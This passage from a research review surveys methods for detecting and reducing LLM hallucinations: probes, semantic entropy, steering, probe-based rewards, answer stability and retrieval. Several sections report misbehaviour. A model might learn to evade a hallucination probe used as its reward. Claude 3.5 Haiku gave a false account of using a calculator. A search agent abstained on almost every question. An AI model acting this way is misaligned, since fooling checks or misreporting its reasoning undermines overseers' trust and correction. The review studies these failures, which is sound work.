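Most warnings are justified if three in ten entities are false, but if only one in a hundred is false, about 14 of every 15 warnings are mistaken, and readers will probably learn to ignore them. The same detector therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. Raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more errors unflagged.

### Semantic entropy: how much do repeated answers differ?

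Errors can also be detected without access to activations. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. They ask a model the same question several times (ten in their main tests), group the answers by meaning and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "14 March 1871" and "March 14th, 1871" count as one answer.

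In its simplest form, semantic entropy is

−Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. The fuller version also uses the probabilities that the model gave to its answers. Here are four possible results for Agnes Tolley, who was born on 14 March.

| Ten answers to "When was Agnes Tolley born?" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 14 March, ten times | 0 |
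| 14 March five times, 14 May three times, 2 June twice | 1.03 |
| Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| 14 May, ten times | 0 |

The second and third results correctly suggest doubt. The last is false but gets the same score as the first, because the method measures only disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation. Farquhar also warned in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method would not catch a model's consistent mistakes.

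The grouping can also go wrong. When Llama 2 70B dated the launch of a British television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the software put the answers in separate groups and predicted a confabulation, although both answers were acceptable.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79. Measuring the spread of exact wordings instead gave 0.69, and so did a classifier trained on the model's activations. Obeso and colleagues later found a clear advantage for probes. Their results for Llama 3.3 70B, given as AUC, were:

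| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on general subjects | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The length of the answers explains part of the disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues mostly tested single sentences, and their method is awkward to apply to a paragraph with dozens of claims. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy did about as well as the linear probe. Obeso and colleagues also had about 25,000 labelled answers to train on. Semantic entropy needs no labels and works on closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see.

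### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They compared a model's most probable answer with 15 sampled answers and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

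The researchers then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The table shows the range of AUC over the eight combinations of model and question type.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
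| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the researchers chose errors whose answers never vary. Its score can even fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes do vary. The drop in the probes' performance is more informative. Activations still hold some evidence about repeated errors, but less of it, and a probe finds even less when the questions come from a different set.

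A second model can supply some of the missing evidence, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through another model, trained a probe on that model's activations and combined its score with the score from the original model's probe. When both probes were trained on the same question set, AUC for detecting repeated errors rose to 0.81–0.93.

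When the second model is much larger, though, its probe alone scores almost as well as the two probes combined. For science answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and the combination scored 0.879. This is closer to checking answers with a more knowledgeable model than to detecting uncertainty inside the first one.

### How a familiar name can trigger an invented answer

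The internal signal seems to come partly from recognizing names. The evidence comes from studies that break activations down into features, which are patterns that appear when the text involves a particular concept. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few patterns in a large dictionary.

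Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to the real song title "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

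In work published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, Anthropic proposed how such features control refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for familiar names and known answers suppress it, which allows the model to reply. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude did not recognise the name and said it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball.

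But a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, apparently enough to hold back the refusal. A model could make the same error about Tolley if its training text listed her among Victorian botanists but never gave her birthday. The mechanism would also explain why the models in HalluHard guessed more about obscure real items than about invented ones.

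### Testing the mechanism by steering activations

Both groups tested their explanation by strengthening or weakening features while the model ran. The usual technique, activation steering, adds a multiple of a feature's pattern to the activations:

new activations = old activations + *α* × pattern

A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

| Model | Change | Result |
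|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strengthen known-answer features for Batkin | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Weaken known-answer features for Jordan | Sometimes gives an unsure reply, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Weaken familiar-name and known-answer features for Karpathy | Eventually refuses |
| Gemma 2 2B | Strengthen an unknown-name feature on 100 questions about unknown names | Refuses nearly every time |
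| Gemma 2 2B | Alter the weights so that no part of the model can produce that feature | Refuses far less often |

In Gemma, strengthening the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model. Those parts normally retrieve facts associated with the name, so the feature seems to interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning apparently used a form of recognition that the model had already learned in pretraining.

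The interventions show that these features can cause refusals and invented answers, but not that they explain most of them. Strengthening Gemma's known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Claude, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The changes were also very large. In Gemma, the added pattern was about twice the size of the activations. Anthropic's researchers needed such strong changes in Claude that they concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

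Steering is also crude. The same steering that stopped Gemma from inventing facts about unknown players made it refuse a question about a famous one. Applying it to every question makes the model more likely to refuse any of them, without helping it tell which facts it can recall.

### Acting on a warning while the model writes

A probe can instead trigger an intervention only where it detects a likely error. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer SimpleQA questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider that too large a loss for practical use.

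The adapters in the stronger probe change the model's weights, so they can also change what it writes. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions largely solved this. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe with this penalty kept an AUC of 0.89, and an AI judge slightly preferred the modified model's answers to the original's.

Looking for invented entities can also miss false claims about how real ones are related. An error about whether Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper contains no invented name, because both the person and the paper are real. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to detect such errors, although their labels sometimes included them.

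### Using probes as a training reward

Checking long answers by web search is expensive during reinforcement learning, so an internal signal that takes little compute is attractive as a reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this at the interpretability company Goodfire with Google's Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate text whether to maintain, retract or correct it.

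Two more probes then score the retraction or correction. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for readability and relevance, so an unreadable correction earns little even with a high probe score. All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and using them cost about one-ninetieth of what using Gemini cost per rewarded correction.

The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model and kept its performance on standard benchmarks. But the system includes the probes, which continue to monitor the answers after training, and a step that samples 32 corrections and keeps the best. The reduction breaks down as follows:

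| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections appear in the answer while the model is still writing it | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the claims they address | 13 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from monitoring and correcting. Training adds a useful amount to this, but a user who received only the trained model would get a much smaller benefit. The trained system achieved a 31% reduction without inserting corrections into the unfinished answer. The untrained model did about as well when it had the probes and inserted corrections.

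### Do models know when they are wrong?

A model's internal signals sometimes contain information missing from its output. Gemma 2 2B tended to answer "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown person or film, even though its internal features distinguished known from unknown names. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar gap in an explanation from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrote that it had found a cosine using a calculator it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation. When a user suggested an answer, the researchers could trace how the model worked backwards from it to a matching intermediate step.

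These findings count against the claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that models have no mechanism for estimating missing knowledge. But detecting missing knowledge is different from detecting falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its statement is true. If the training text repeated Tolley's misprinted birthday many times, the model could recall 14 May as easily as a true date, and a probe that detects recall would not flag the error. The repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied may include such cases, but the study did not establish what caused them.

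How well a probe transfers to new material depends on its training data. On trivia, probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of probes trained on trivia, but on long answers the trivia-trained probes were about 0.10 behind. The good results in mathematics suggest that the signal covers more than made-up names. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) found that probes trained to predict semantic entropy transferred to unfamiliar questions better than probes trained to predict correctness. Semantic entropy probes also need no labels and only one answer in use. But an error repeated across answers has a semantic entropy of zero, so these probes should tend to miss it too.

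Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text written by other models, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This is useful in practice, but it weakens the idea that a probe detects a model's private awareness that it is guessing. The probe must be detecting something a model computes when it reads any claim, including claims it didn't write. Probes on small models did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the small models lacked the relevant facts.

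Using a probe as a reward creates another difficulty, because the errors that survive training will tend to be those the probe can't detect. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and the probe flags 70. Training eliminates 60 of the flagged claims and 5 of the others. The model now makes only 35 false claims, but the unchanged probe flags just 10 of them, so its detection rate has fallen from 70% to 29%.

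A worse outcome is possible if the reward is computed from the activations of the model being trained. The model could then earn more reward by changing its activations so that the probe doesn't flag its false claims, while still making them. Prasad and colleagues prevent this during training by computing the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model could still learn wordings that the frozen copy's probes score too highly. A developer could detect either problem by regularly sampling claims that the probe passed and checking them against outside sources.

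## Do models give stable answers across wording, conversation and repeated runs?

Semantic entropy uses disagreement between a model's repeated answers as a warning, but someone who asks only once gets no warning. Models' answers are most stable when the complete question is in a single message, and vary much more in conversations. On tasks with many steps, even rare errors make failure likely.

### Random sampling

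Two runs of the same question can give different answers because the software usually picks each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose Agnes Tolley was born in March, and a model gives "March" a probability of 60% and "May" 40%. At a temperature of 1, it names the wrong month in 40% of runs. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so the model is wrong in about 31% of runs. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so it answers "March" every time. If the probabilities were reversed, it would be wrong every time at zero.

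*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) ran the same tasks repeatedly and measured the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores across runs, on a 100-point scale. When GPT-4o received complete instructions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 shrank this gap from 17.8 points to 2.8.

### Why outputs still differ at temperature zero

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

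The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), traced the changing order of additions to the way servers batch requests. A server processes many users' requests together, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The numerical differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text follows from that choice.

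The company's engineers asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the experiment shows that the wording varies between runs, but it doesn't measure how often the facts change.

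When the engineers kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. On a smaller model, the change raised the time to process 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, although the engineers had done little to optimise it.

### Rewording

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still change its answer when the question is reworded. Different words produce different activations, and next-token prediction doesn't require two versions of a question to lead to the same answer.

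Laban and colleagues rewrote complete instructions as lists of short points. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, but three of the weaker ones kept only 86% to 92%. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in the format of tool data well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The newest models were modestly better at handling reworded instructions. Both studies compare average scores, which can hide changes in individual answers, as *Same Question, Different Answers* showed.

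### Instructions that arrive piece by piece

People often explain what they want over several messages. To simulate this, Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours to have 60. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and it may keep that answer afterwards.

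Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance in conversations was 39% lower than with complete instructions. Scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Most of the loss therefore came from models failing in some conversations at tasks they could complete in others.

The models tended to answer too early and then rely on their own mistaken attempts. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others, and their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for unfounded assumptions. Setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points, because one different token early in a conversation can change everything after it. In translation, however, two models lost no quality when a document arrived two sentences at a time, since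 they could translate each part separately.

Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than the simulated ones, because their simulated user always eventually supplied all the necessary information. But a real user can point out a wrong assumption, which the simulated user was not set up to do. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Repeating the instructions helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% when the instructions were spread over several messages. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the score to 76.6%. Putting all the pieces into one message at the start of a new conversation raised it to 90.9%, so a user whose conversation has gone wrong will usually do better to start a new one with all the instructions in the first message.

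### Positions that drift

A long conversation can also change the positions a model takes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. The table shows how often the stated position changed.

| Model | After ten rounds of debate | After reading | After web research |
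|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The debates covered moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the reading and research covered politics, so differences between the columns may come from the topic as well as the activity. Two models had also already disagreed on each of the safety questions, which probably made changes more likely.

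*The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng on AIhub, says Grok 4 was "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. In the experiment, the model only read the text in its input, and its weights did not change. The summary also reports that models moved toward what they had read, which random variation alone would not explain.

A good argument should be able to change a model's answer to a moral dilemma, and stability only requires the model to ignore things that should not matter. A mismatch between what a model says and what it does is harder to defend. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position 24.9% of the time and its choice of actions 40.0% of the time. Someone who checks for drift by asking the model for its position may therefore miss much of it.

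### Recovering from a false claim

Factual questions make it clearer which answer the model should return to. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer over several messages and then withdrew it. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each answered 500 questions from two multiple-choice tests, giving 14 combinations of model and test. Shnaidman counted a combination as recovered if the model's accuracy and answer probabilities nearly matched those from a conversation without the false claim.

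| Attempt at recovery | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier claim | 2 of 14 |
| User admits that the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Software deletes the earlier messages | 14 of 14 |

A model computes its next token from all the text in its input, and a retraction adds to that text without removing the false claim. Deleting only the most forceful of the messages in which the user pressured the model reduced the effect, but the effect disappeared only when all of those messages were deleted. The conversation also contained the model's own replies, so some of the effect may come from consistency with its earlier answers rather than from the user's pressure.

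When Shnaidman added a passage marked as trusted, without deleting anything from the conversation, accuracy rose to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a simple request to ignore the claim. The passage came from the test's reference answers, so this result is an upper limit for retrieval. The test used small models and forceful, scripted pressure, and larger models may recover more easily.

### Updates behind an unchanged name

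A developer can change a model's weights or standing instructions without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Users then get different answers to the same questions and may not know why.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, which tested whether ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 encouraged delusional or conspiratorial thinking. When the researchers tested the same API endpoint (the address through which software reaches a model) two months apart, the behaviour had completely reversed. Results from the API also differed greatly from those in the chat interface that most people use. With so few conversations, some of the difference could be chance, but an evaluation's results can't be assumed to hold after the developer changes the model.

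### Small errors over many steps

An agent may need to take dozens of actions in a row, and one mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without error is *pⁿ*. With 99% success per step, an agent completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time. With 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time, and reaching 99% for the whole task requires about 99.99% per step.

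This calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, 99% success per step gives about 61% over 100 steps. Errors can also make later errors more likely, as when models in the conversations studied by Laban and colleagues built on their own wrong answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes agents' ability to complete increasingly long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

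### Succeeding every time

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it can repeat its successes. Researchers can check this with pass^*k*, which counts a task only if all *k* attempts at it succeed. Another measure, pass@*k*, requires only one success in *k* attempts. The table compares two invented agents with the same average success rate.

| Measure | Always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks | Solves each task 60% of the time |
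|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 60% | 8% |

Rabanser and colleagues ran their 15 models five times on each task from GAIA and from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it. For each task, they calculated consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The result is 1 if all five runs agree and 0.04 if they split three to two.

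Consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to approach a task. The measure may also contribute, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent. The measure deliberately excludes accuracy, so a model can complete many more tasks without improving its consistency score. This helps explain how consistency could improve only slightly while the length of tasks that models can complete grew rapidly.

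### METR's two horizons

The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

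If the chance of failure were the same for every minute of a task, the success rate would fall exponentially with the task's length. A model with a 50% horizon of *h*, meaning that it completes tasks of length *h* half the time, would have a 0.5^(*t*/*h*) chance of completing a task of length *t*. This chance is 80% when *t* is about 0.32*h*.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. If the model's failure rate were constant over the length of a task, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

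The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed the constant failure rate as a starting assumption, but he withdrew it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton's curve is equivalent to 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* = 1 gives the constant rate and *k* below 1 means that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. For AI agents, *k* was about 0.6. The next table applies both values of *k* to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

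| Failure rate | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Declining (*k* = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |

The decline may occur because a model cannot do some tasks, whatever their length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. But even the declining rate predicts a longer 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 than METR measured, which Ord suspects is due to noise in the data for individual models.

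The 99% horizon matters for much practical work but is far less certain. Hamilton's and METR's curves fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

Newer models have much longer 50% horizons, but the estimates are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models when it moved to a larger set of tasks, so the new figures are not strictly comparable with the older ones for Opus 4.5.

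METR reports that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar growth trend to the 50% horizon, so Marcus goes too far in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) when he objects that a graph based on 50% success gives no information about reliable performance. He is right that the 80% level is much lower. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear tests of success, whereas much real work is messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter 80% horizons on real work than forecasts based on METR's figures imply.

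### Which remedies make answers more stable?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and voting over several answers can each make a model's answers agree across repeated runs, but the answer they agree on may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues observe that calibration and safety have improved more than consistency, which they take as a sign that developers train for the first two. They propose training for consistency too.

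Good evidence from retrieval can outweigh a false claim made earlier in a conversation. Retrieval can also make answers vary, since the same search may return different pages next month. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 still did worse when they received instructions in pieces. Probes and semantic entropy can flag a doubtful answer, but they don't make repeated runs more consistent.

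None of these methods prevents a developer from changing the model. An organisation that depends on stable answers needs to use a fixed version if the developer offers one, or else repeat its own tests regularly.

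## What happens when the methods are tested side by side or combined?

Reinforcement learning, retrieval and methods based on explanations or internal signals mostly address different failures, so a combined system can avoid more errors than any one method. But the combined gain is usually smaller than the sum of the separate gains, because two methods may catch the same errors and miss the same ones.

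The table rates the methods against six failures. Evidence is strong if several studies of different models agree, moderate if the studies are few or mostly used small models, and weak if it is indirect or comes from one experiment.

| Failure | Reinforcement learning | Retrieval | Explanations and internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Does not supply it (moderate) | Supplies it if the search finds it (strong) | Do not supply it (moderate) |
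| Misremembered fact | Adds few right answers (moderate) | Supplies the correct version (strong) | Check questions fix some errors but lose some right answers (weak) |
| Misread source | Helps or harms, depending on the reward (moderate) | Does not prevent it (strong) | Flawed explanations can expose it (weak) |
| Faulty inference | Helps where a program can check answers (moderate) | Helps if it puts the relevant facts in the input (weak) | Written reasoning and voting help (strong) |
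| Unrecognised ignorance | Helps if errors cost more than abstaining (moderate) | May encourage guessing (weak) | Probes and repeated answers expose much of it (moderate) |
| Unstable answer | Can make runs agree, even on a wrong answer (weak) | Can outweigh a false claim, but search results change (weak) | Voting can make runs agree, even on a wrong answer (weak) |

Only retrieval supplies facts that the model lacks, but it also gives the model sources to misread.

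### Retrieval against fine-tuning for new facts

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of giving a model new facts. The researchers tested three small open models on 910 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023. These events happened after the models' training data ended. The researchers trained each model further on the text, let it retrieve passages from the text, or did both. One version of the training added ten paraphrases of every passage.

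| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the text | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Retrieval scored much higher than fine-tuning, and adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered every score. The paraphrases helped, which fits the idea that models struggle to learn a fact from a single mention. On established subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, the differences were much smaller, but retrieval still beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons.

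The news test favours retrieval because its questions came from the passages the system could search. Finding the right passage is harder on the open web, and a model may not follow it, as *FineTuneBench* (2024), a later study of commercial fine-tuning services, cautions.

### The same models on recall, search and grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite scores models separately on several kinds of factual task. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give results for 15 models. Apart from a test with images, the suite has three parts:

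- **Recall** has 2,104 questions of interest to many users, all with answers in Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions that five open models had failed to answer without search.
- **Search** has 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same search engine.
- **Grounding** asks models to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about a document of up to 32,000 tokens, without using outside knowledge.

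The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Recall | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

A model's rank on one part does not reliably predict its rank on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score of the 15 models but the third-lowest search score. Its successor scored 20 points higher on search and 13 higher on recall, but 5 lower on grounding.

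Search seems to make up for much of a model's weakness in recall. Across the 15 models, recall scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4%, but search scores only from 60.0% to 83.8%. But the difference between a model's two scores does not measure the effect of search, because the two tests use different questions, which the researchers filtered differently. Measuring that effect requires running the same questions with search on and off, as HalluHard does.

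The search results also show that declining more questions does not guarantee better answers to the rest. Claude 4.5 Opus declined 16.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro 4.4%, but their accuracy on the ones they attempted was almost the same, at 88.2% and 87.6%.

Google's models graded the recall and search answers. A mixed panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking on recall, which makes favouritism towards Google's models less likely on that test. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the suite's examples. Kaggle, which runs the leaderboard, keeps the rest private.

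By March 2026, the best scores had risen by about two points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search (85.6%) and recall (78.9%), and GPT-5.2 led on grounding (76.2%). These figures come second-hand from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The newsletter lists 67.7% as the highest overall average, but Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 68.8% in December, so its list may be incomplete or the leaderboard may have changed.

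### Why a fair comparison of all three families is missing

No published test seems to compare current versions of all three kinds of method on the same model, with the same questions and scoring. Studies of reinforcement learning often count right, wrong and declined answers, HalluHard counts unsupported claims, and studies of probes report AUC. An AUC alone doesn't show how many errors a system would avoid.

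Results also depend on the base model. In Wei, Yang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen lost far more correct answers than Llama under the same penalty for errors.

Surveys have not filled this gap. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) found in *Hallucinations in LLMs* that most earlier surveys cover only one or two of the stages from cause to prevention. Their own survey covers all the stages but draws on only 30 papers. They dropped another 58 candidates because they could not get the full text.

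*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the methods side by side. It compares chain of thought, retrieval, reinforcement learning without search and reinforcement learning with search on the same base models. It does not test internal signals, and its reward gives no credit for abstaining.

### Training a model to search

Suppose a user asks where Agnes Tolley's teacher was born. A single search for the question may return only pages about Tolley. A model trained with Search-R1 can work in steps:

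1. It reasons in writing and writes a query for the teacher's name between special markers.
2. The software detects the markers, runs the search and inserts the results into the text.
3. The model reads the name and writes a second query for the teacher's birthplace.
4. It gives an answer, unless it first reaches a limit on the number of steps.

During training, an answer scores 1 if it exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The weight adjustments exclude the retrieved passages because the model did not write them.

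Across seven sets of questions, Search-R1 scored 41% higher than the retrieval baselines with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% higher with a 3-billion-parameter one. These are relative gains, so a 41% gain would raise a score of 30% to about 42%. *ReSearch* (2025) uses a similar method and, like Search-R1, gives the model no worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

Worked examples can help, though. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents from Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on three sets of questions that require combining facts. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from a larger model gave 53.0% accuracy, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 55.2%. Reinforcement learning without the examples gave 49.3%. In a second pair of runs with the same right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning gave 54.4% with the examples and 47.2% without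 them. The gain from adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning was therefore small and somewhat uncertain.

The agent that scored 55.2% got nearly all the other questions wrong, because its reward gave it no reason to abstain. A fixed reward for abstaining can correct this, but the model may then collapse into abstaining, as it did in Arora and colleagues' mathematics training. Without the worked examples, a reward of 0.05 led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions, because writing a refusal is much easier than completing several searches.

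Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the reward to each question. They first estimated *p*, the chance that a model without abstention training would answer correctly, and set the basic reward for abstaining at

1 − *p*^*γ*

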